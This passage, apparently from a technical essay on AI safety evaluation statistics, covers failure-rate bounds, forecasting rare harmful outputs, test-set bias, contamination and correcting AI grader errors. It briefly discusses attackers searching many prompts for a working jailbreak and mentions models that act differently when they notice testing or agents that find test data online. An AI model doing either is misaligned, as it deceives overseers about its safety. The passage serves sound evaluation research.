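All of these bounds treat the trials as independent. Suppose the tester wrote 50 prompts and reworded each one 20 ways. If all the versions of a prompt always give the same result, the test amounts to 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%, or up to 58,000 failures in a million uses. If the versions agree only partly, the bound lies in between. For a correlation of 0.5, the clustered statistical model from Bowyer and colleagues gives about 1.7%.

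When a test finds failures, the tester can estimate the correlation from how they cluster. A test with no failures doesn't provide this information, because every result is the same. The tester can then take the cautious choice and count only the 50 prompts, or use a correlation from a similar test that did find failures.

Rare failures seem to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small AI models many variations of school mathematics problems. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A tester who never used 2/7 for that fraction would have missed most of the failures, however much they varied the names and other numbers.

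### Extrapolating to the scale of real use

The rule of three uses only the fact that no request produced a failure, but some requests come closer to failure than others. An AI model that refuses a request once might comply on one attempt in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Anthropic researchers, uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that the test was too small to show.

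They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behavior. In large deployments, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these will go, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which does for the maximum of many values roughly what the central limit theorem does for their average. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum follows one of three types of distribution. They assume the type called Gumbel, for which a simple procedure works:

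1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful response.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use.

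For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2, an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a probability of 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so the line reaches −0.5 at one query in 100,000. That score corresponds to 19%, so the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful response about 19% of the time, even if the tester saw none.

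Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

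The average error across all sizes was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be tiny. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the forecasts went no further than 10,000 queries.

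Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one response, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, for up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. Real deployments can involve billions of queries, and nobody has checked whether the line holds at that scale. The method gives no interval around its forecast, so a reader can't tell a good forecast from one that is off by a factor of a thousand.

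### Later tests of the extrapolation

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven AI models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

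They trace the error to several causes. Even when the true relationship is a straight line, a fit to ten scores is noisy, and the usual way of plotting the scores tends to make forecasts too high. If the relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. Forecasts also come out too low when the test set happens to lack a rare, riskier kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the safer prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is of a much riskier kind, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while 90,000 uses will contain about 90.

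This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. An AI model wrote all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, and real conversations vary much more. Pernice and Aranguri similarly point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies between the prompts in a dataset more than how the AI model behaves in any one situation.

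Even when the highest scores lie near a line, estimates based on them can be unreliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly high toxicity scores become rarer, with and without a small disturbance to an AI model's inputs. The disturbance seemed to change this measure by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the change was only 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller sample had passed a standard test of fit, and its estimate used the top 100 scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues used for their line.

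Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the AI model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, the training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so a developer would need to check the result with other tests.

Another approach is to make failures common enough to count. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the AI model and then weight each response to correct for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, it counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

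Pernice and Aranguri instead blend the original AI model with an unsafe version in varying proportions. They measure how often the blends comply and extend the trend to the original. They studied requests that the AI model Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, and predicted which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method predicted this as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. This comparison shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each failure rate correctly. Both methods estimate how often a given request succeeds, so a tester still has to know which requests people will send.

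### When the prompts in use are different

To turn any of these results into a failure rate in use, the tester must assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. The rule of three and the Clopper-Pearson bound also require independent trials, the Bayesian bounds add a prior, and Jones and colleagues' forecast adds the assumption of a straight line. With importance sampling, the tester can oversample dangerous prompts, but only if they know how common such prompts are in use.

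For rare failures, even a small mismatch between test prompts and real ones matters. If one real prompt in 10,000 is a working attack of a kind missing from the test, a million prompts will produce about 100 failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount at their extremes.

The assumption fails completely under deliberate misuse, because attackers look for prompts that work. Suppose one random prompt in 100,000 gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly find none. But an attacker who automatically tries 100,000 such prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it or publish it. The failure rate on that attacker's later requests could be close to 100%, even though the rate on random prompts is still 0.001%. Jones and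 colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt to the AI model's responses.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at finding failures. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but these may not be enough against a government with large resources. If skilled, well-funded testers find no failures, their result is useful evidence of how hard the model is to break, but the rule of three can't convert it into a failure rate.

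### Comparing versions of an AI model

A bound that holds only for stated prompts can still help a developer compare versions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) take this view of their estimates in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate artificial prompts from an exactly specified distribution and measure how often AI models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They reach rare cases in stages. For instance, they find the worst tenth of responses, generate prompts similar to the ones that produced them, find the worst tenth of the new responses, and multiply the probabilities. They call the results "controlled reference measures" and say these are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

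Suppose an old version fails on 12 of 1,000 independent prompts and a new version fails on none of the 1,000. If the two versions were equally safe, the chance that all 12 differences would favor the same version would be about 1 in 2,000. This is strong evidence of an improvement on such prompts, whatever the failure rate in use. The evidence would be much weaker if the developer had trained the new version on those 12 prompts, so the comparison needs prompts that were not used in training.

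A test that finds no failures in either of two models can't rank them. Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% for two AI models on the same type of problem, a difference of 2.4 times. At those rates, a test of 1,000 problems would have a 42% chance of finding no failures in either model. They calculate that ordinary sampling takes about 10 million trials to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. They cut the number of trials by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause errors.

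Williams and colleagues report such a tie. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0% for extremist content on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, but their rates in real ChatGPT conversations were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

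## Why more test questions can make an interval less trustworthy

A mismatch between test prompts and real ones matters for common failures as well as rare ones. Adding questions from the same source narrows the interval but leaves the mismatch unchanged, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the real failure rate.

### Squared error is variance plus squared bias

Suppose an AI model succeeds at 60% of the tasks that users give it. The test set has too many easy tasks, so the model's average score over many such tests would be 65%, a bias of 5 points. If $\hat{s}$ is the score on one test, $\theta$ the true rate and $b$ the bias, the average squared error is

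$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{s}-\theta)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) + b^2.$$

The error is a chance deviation from the average score plus the bias, $b$. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the variance plus $b^2$, because the cross term is $2b$ times the average chance deviation, which is zero. With $n$ independent questions the variance is about $p(1-p)/n$, so it shrinks as the test grows, but the bias term doesn't contain $n$.

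The table shows the result in percentage points. The typical total error is the square root of the average squared error, and every row uses the standard error for a 60% rate.

| Questions | Standard error | 95% margin | Typical total error | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 82% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 10% |
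| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | almost 0% |

Increasing the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 reduces the score's typical error from 7 points to 5. But the margin shrinks much faster, from 9.6 points to 1. The typical error is then five times the margin, so the interval is more misleading than it was with 100 questions.

For any bias, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{b}{SE}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{b}{SE}\right),$$

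where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Only the ratio of bias to standard error matters. Coverage is 92% when the bias is half a standard error, 83% when it is one, 48% when it is two and 15% when it is three.

The bias equals the standard error when $n = p(1-p)/b^2$. For a rate of 60%, that is 96 questions if the bias is 5 points, 600 if it is 2 points and 2,400 if it is 1 point. A biased test of any length has a larger average squared error than an unbiased test with this number of questions. With a 5-point bias, the limit is 96, and 10,000 questions give about the same average squared error as 95 unbiased ones. A developer who already has 1,000 questions could write 9,000 more and reduce the typical error from 5.2 points to 5.0. Halving the bias instead, with the original 1,000 questions, would reduce it to 2.9.

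### Surveys and election polls

Statisticians who work on surveys have studied this problem for much longer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for the error of a sample average, which holds however the sample came about:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, and $\rho$ is the *data defect correlation*, the correlation between a member's value and whether that member is in the sample. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to answer.

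From a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, respond with that correlation, the square-root factor is 9.95, $\sigma$ is about 0.5 and the error is 2.5 points, about the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. The usual formula gives 2.3 million responses a standard error of 0.03 points, so the estimate lies about 75 standard errors from the truth. An error this large occurs if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else respond.

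People who build AI test sets also choose their questions instead of drawing them at random. In the 60% example, a bias of 5 points arises if the question writers are 24% more likely to include a task that the AI model passes than one that it fails. The results would not show this bias, because they contain only the tasks that the writers included. Meng points out that, in general, a sample has no direct information about its own data defect correlation. Finding it requires comparing the estimate with the truth from another source.

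Elections provide that comparison. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaigns, when few voters were still changing their minds. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most stated margins implied. The 95% intervals contained the actual result for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

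Across all the elections, the errors averaged about zero, so the polls did not favor either party overall. But within a single election, they tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest this happened because pollsters had trouble reaching the same groups and used similar rules to guess who would vote.

Averaging results from several AI test sets may only partly fix this problem. If ten test sets each had an unrelated bias of about 5 points, their average would typically be off by only 1.6 points. But any bias that all ten share would remain in the average in full. Test sets may well share some biases, since their builders borrow one another's categories of harm and often use the same few AI models to write the prompts.

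### New questions from the same recipe

AI researchers rarely have anything like an election result to check a score against, but they can build a second test set by the same method and see whether the score is similar. The best-known attempt used ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave annotators the same instructions. The best model scored 82.9% on the original images, with a 95% interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, but only 72.2% on the new ones. The drop was about 30 times the original margin of error, and the other models they tested also did much worse on the new images.

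Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Sampling error could account for about 1 point at most. The second explanation was that researchers had tuned their models to the original images over a decade of reuse, which should have made the newest models drop the most. Instead, the newest models dropped slightly less than older ones. Each extra point on the original images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. This left a difference between the two sets of images, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new ones were slightly harder.

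A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets by measuring how often annotators accepted each image's label, then picking new images with the same acceptance rates as the old ones. These rates were noisy because each image had only about ten annotators. The new images came from a pool with many unclear pictures, so a high rate was more often due to luck than it was for the original images. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 annotators per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

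So the replication was also biased, and that bias caused most of the apparent failure of the original score. A gap between two test sets shows that at least one of them is off, but finding out which takes further work. Still, even 3.6 points is about ten times the best model's margin of error on the original test set.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied the same idea to language models, using new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models scored clearly lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

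One reason for such drops is *contamination*, the presence of test questions in an AI model's training data. Anyone who trains on internet text may include published test sets by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 test sets and found that some base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.

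Even a small amount of contamination can matter. If an AI model would normally pass 60% of the questions but has memorized the answers to one in eight, it scores 65%, which gives the same 5-point bias as in the table. Adding questions from the same leaked source doesn't remove the bias.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect of contamination by putting copies of a mathematics test into the training data of small AI models. A model with just one copy in its training data did better than the fitted trend predicted for unlimited training on clean data. More training on fresh data weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different in leading models.

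### Easy questions asked more than once

Scores on the same questions can differ by about 10 points depending on which quantity is estimated. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related versions.

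Part of this drop is arithmetic. An AI model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The 97% is still a valid estimate of how many answers will be right, which is what matters to someone who checks each one. Someone who wants to hand over a whole type of task and stop checking needs a figure closer to the 86%.

For a score of 97% on 544 prompts, the simple formula gives a margin of 1.4 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.5 points. Both intervals are far above 86%, and the narrower one would be more misleading to a reader who cares about consistency.

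Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes sense for a test meant to find weaknesses, but it builds in the correlation that Meng's identity describes, so accuracy on easy questions in general is probably higher than 96% to 98%. Among the remaining mistakes, 73% involved visual perception, so someone who uses an AI model only for text should expect a different accuracy rate.

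### Set-up and scaffolds

A tester can also keep the questions fixed and change how the AI model takes the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many such tests, compared the choices testers make at each stage. On GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, one open AI model scored between 74% and 80% under different instructions and temperatures, a range that chance could explain. Developers' reported scores on this test also match those from independent runs. The set-up now seems to matter little for simple questions with fixed answers.

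It matters much more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A score of 70% on 500 independent problems has a margin of error of 4 points. With 5,000 problems the margin would shrink to 1.3 points, but the scaffold's effect would be just as large. Gringras found shifts of similar size on safety tests in the experiments described earlier.

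Testers often reach an AI model through an outside company that runs it on its own computers, and these companies introduce errors too. Epoch AI found that some returned error messages or cut answers short. One did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this comparison, though it normally removes them before publishing a score. The companies also ran a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem for safety testing, which has to happen around the time of release to affect the release decision.

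Adding questions doesn't average out any of these faults, because each one affects the whole run. To find them, a tester has to vary the set-up and see how much the score changes.

### When the score is a lower bound

Many set-up faults shift scores in the same direction. An AI model with too few tools, too little time to reason or a badly configured connection scores lower than it could, which researchers call *under-elicitation*. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. Epoch AI found that one open model needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer the GPQA-Diamond questions properly, and that some companies set a lower limit.

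Under-elicitation makes the upper end of the interval unreliable but leaves the lower end usable. Suppose the true rate is 60% and a poor set-up lowers the average score by 5 points, to 55%. With 1,000 questions, the lower end of the interval will almost always be below 60%, so it is still a sound, though cautious, lower limit. The upper end will reach 60% only about one time in ten. A developer can therefore rely on the lower end to show that an AI model has an ability, but not on the upper end to show that it lacks a dangerous one.

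Barnett and Thiergart's reading of test results as lower bounds holds only if the errors that raise scores don't outweigh those that lower them. Contamination and cheating both raise scores, and Epoch AI warns that agents with web access can sometimes find the test's data online. AI models that notice they are being tested may also behave differently, and only a comparison with real use can measure the difference. If an agent has a poor scaffold and the test set has leaked, its score could be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

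The right amount of effort also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends the leading commercial products for finding out what the best models can do. For a safety test, the relevant scaffold is probably the best one available to someone who wants to misuse the model, possibly one that doesn't exist yet.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

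A comparison between AI models can be correct even when a bias makes their individual scores wrong. If a test set is too easy and raises two models' scores by 5 points each, the difference between them is still right. On the new ImageNet images, all the models scored lower, but most kept roughly the same rank. Among the top models, whose scores were close, the one that had been fourth came first and the former leader came third. Biases that differ between models, such as contamination or a scaffold that suits one of them better, do not cancel out in a comparison.

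When two models are close, very little is enough to swap them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, studied this on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The site turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which gives each AI model a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

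$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to change which model came first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and in the two removed votes, one of them had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have unusual influence. If a favorite has an estimated 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its estimated strength about 19 times as much as a win raises it.

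Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, so their result is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would usually change nothing. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team, which suggests that close rankings are fragile in general. Reporting intervals and declaring a tie when they overlap helps, but in some of the datasets a model that was the sole leader even by that rule lost its position after the researchers dropped a small fraction of the votes.

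Having more votes did not protect a ranking. MT-bench was the sturdiest of the tests Huang and colleagues examined, though it was much smaller, with 3,355 votes by expert judges on 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required dropping 92 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the better questions probably explain this. The size of the gap between the leaders also matters, so the comparison isn't clean evidence for either explanation.

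More votes narrow the interval around the difference between two models until it excludes zero, even if the difference comes only from a small bias. Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and voters' preference for length raises its win rate from 50% to 51%. After 1,000 votes, the 95% interval around 51% has a margin of 3.1 points and includes a tie. After 100,000 votes, the margin is 0.3 points and the interval excludes a tie, so the model with longer answers appears to be better.

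### Claiming only benchmark accuracy

A tester could reply that the interval was meant to describe only benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on exactly these questions. On that reading, an unrepresentative choice of questions is not an error, because the tester claims nothing about other questions. Contamination is not an error either, since an AI model that has memorized the answers does get these questions right. The interval also wouldn't apply to the new ImageNet images, because they would be a different test.

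The logic is sound, but it rules out the interval that most testers report, because only variation between runs contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. ImageNet is an extreme case because an image classifier of that kind normally gives the same label to the same picture every time, so its accuracy on the original images was 82.9% with no sampling error. An interval from 82.5% to 83.2% makes sense only as a claim about other, similar images, which is the claim the replication tested.

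Even under the narrower claim, accuracy on a fixed set of questions depends on the scaffold, the token limit, which company runs the AI model and any mistakes by the grader. A careful tester would have to state all of these and limit the claim to the questions and conditions tested.

A confidence interval for benchmark accuracy is enough for an engineer checking whether a software update broke something. But a developer deciding whether to release an AI model wants to know how it will respond to requests that nobody has written yet. If the methods section of a safety report limits the interval to benchmark accuracy, the interval doesn't support a conclusion that the model is safe to release.

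## Allowing for mistakes by graders

Most large safety tests use another AI model to grade the tested model's responses, and many smaller ones use people. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) calls AI graders the primary way to evaluate safety at scale. The usual confidence interval treats every grade as correct, so a grader's consistent mistakes bias the score without widening the interval.

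### Correcting the rate

A grader can flag a harmless response or pass a harmful one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true harmful rate is $\theta$, the expected share of flagged responses is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives

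$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

Suppose a grader flags 5% of responses as harmful and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected rate is 0.03/0.78, or about 3.8%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 38 are harmful, and the grader flags 31 of them along with 19 harmless ones. If the specificity were 97% instead, the corrected rate would be 2.6%, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

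| Specificity | Corrected rate, sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 98% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Specificity matters so much here because nearly all the responses are harmless, and any harmless response can be falsely flagged. At a true rate of 3.8%, a one-point error in specificity changes the result about 25 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity. At 95% specificity, false flags could account for the whole 5%.

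If a grader flags 80% of harmful responses and correctly passes 98% of harmless ones, the raw score is too high when the true rate of harmful responses is below about 9% and too low when it is above that. An AI model that gives harmful responses 30% of the time would score about 25%. The grader's mistakes also shrink differences between AI models to 78% of their true size. This 0.78 is the denominator of the formula and is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often.

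### Including the labelled sample in the interval

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, a tester needs some responses that people have labelled too. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and people label another 260 chosen at random from the same test. They find 250 harmless responses, of which the grader passed 245, and 10 harmful ones, of which it flagged 8. This gives the same 98% and 80% as before, but both figures now have sampling error of their own. Lee and colleagues include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

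$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the specificity, $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $n$ is the number of responses with only the grader's label, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. The interval around the corrected estimate of 3.8% runs from 1.3% to 6.4%, or from 1.2% to 6.8% with a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend. The uncorrected interval, from 4.6% to 5.4%, doesn't include the corrected estimate. About 95% of the variance comes from the small labelled sample, so running the grader on more responses would barely narrow the interval.

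Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a much worse grader, which had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. The tester takes the grader's rate on the large set and subtracts its average excess over the human labels on the small one. In the example, the grader flagged 13 of the 260 labelled responses and people found 10 harmful, so the excess is 3/260, or 1.2 points, and the estimate is again 3.8%. The 95% margin is

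$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the human one across the $m$ labelled responses, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the grader's labels. If the grader usually agrees with people, the first term is small and the interval is narrow.

A later version of the method gives the grader's labels a weight. A weight of zero ignores the grader, and a weight of one gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that with a suitable weight its variance is guaranteed to be no higher than with human labels alone. The best weight in the example is about 0.6.

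| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's flags, uncorrected | 5.0% | 0.4 points |
| Correction formula | 3.8% | 2.5 points |
| The 260 human labels alone | 3.8% | 2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8% | 2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 3.8% | 1.7 points |

The correction formula does slightly worse here than ignoring the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues also compared the formula with human labels alone, using votes from Chatbot Arena. None of the seven AI graders they tried was accurate enough for the formula to do better, although one was accurate enough on an easier test set.

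### Reusing labels from another AI model

The formula has an advantage when the labels come from a different AI model. Suppose people labelled responses from an older model with a true harmful rate of 10%. With the same error rates, the grader would flag 9.8% of those responses, 0.2 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 0.2 points to the new model's 5% and estimate 5.2%, while the formula would still give 3.8%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason, but it works only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

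A grader's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI graders mark biology exam answers from two small AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The formula for correcting grader errors, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The graders could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (Youden's J was 0.09 and 0.18) but did much better on Qwen 2.5's (0.38 and 0.53). Because the formula divides by J, it magnified this mismatch.

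Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model estimated the direction of the gap correctly, but its estimates were about three times the true size. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each AI model with an interval, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. This check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the formula still gave a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

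Safety graders have similar trouble. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that one AI grader had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the grader on only 1,437 of them (22%). The paper also tested other graders on balanced sets, where guessing would be right half the time. On undisguised requests, the same grader correctly judged 45% of one AI model's responses and 58% of another's. The sample contains only responses that the first grader had flagged, many of them produced by deliberate attacks, so it leaves out the easy refusals that most graders get right. The title therefore overstates the problem for ordinary testing, and the sample can't be used to calculate specificity.

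Using several AI graders doesn't necessarily help, since on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Sampling more responses also raises the chance of a false failure. If a tester samples 50 harmless responses to one request and counts any flag as a failure, a grader with 98% specificity has a 64% chance of producing a false failure, assuming its mistakes are independent.

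Error rates also depend on the topic and the definition of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI graders are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that conflicted with their default one. A developer with an unusual policy may therefore get a score based on the grader's default definition. The safest approach is to label a new random sample, including responses that the grader passed, for each AI model and each policy.

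### When people disagree

All these methods treat the human label as correct. If people wrongly call 1% of harmless responses harmful, the corrected rate will be about 1 percentage point too high, however many responses they label. Having several people rate each response can reduce careless mistakes. If each rater is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. But adding raters won't resolve a real disagreement about what counts as harmful. For disputed responses, it may be better to estimate the share of people who would call the response harmful.

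In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how many raters each item needs. They simulated human ratings and the outputs of two AI models. One model answers as the human raters do, and the other is the same except for a deliberate disturbance that makes it worse, so a good test should favor the first. They divided fixed budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings between items and raters in different ways, and checked which divisions could detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

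They based the simulations on four collections of real ratings:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each.

The best division depended mainly on the measure. The table compares two measures: agreement with the majority vote, and *total variation*, which is how much the AI model's distribution of answers differs from the human one. The number of ratings is the smallest that was enough to detect the difference for one size of disturbance.

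| Ratings | Majority vote: total ratings | Majority vote: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

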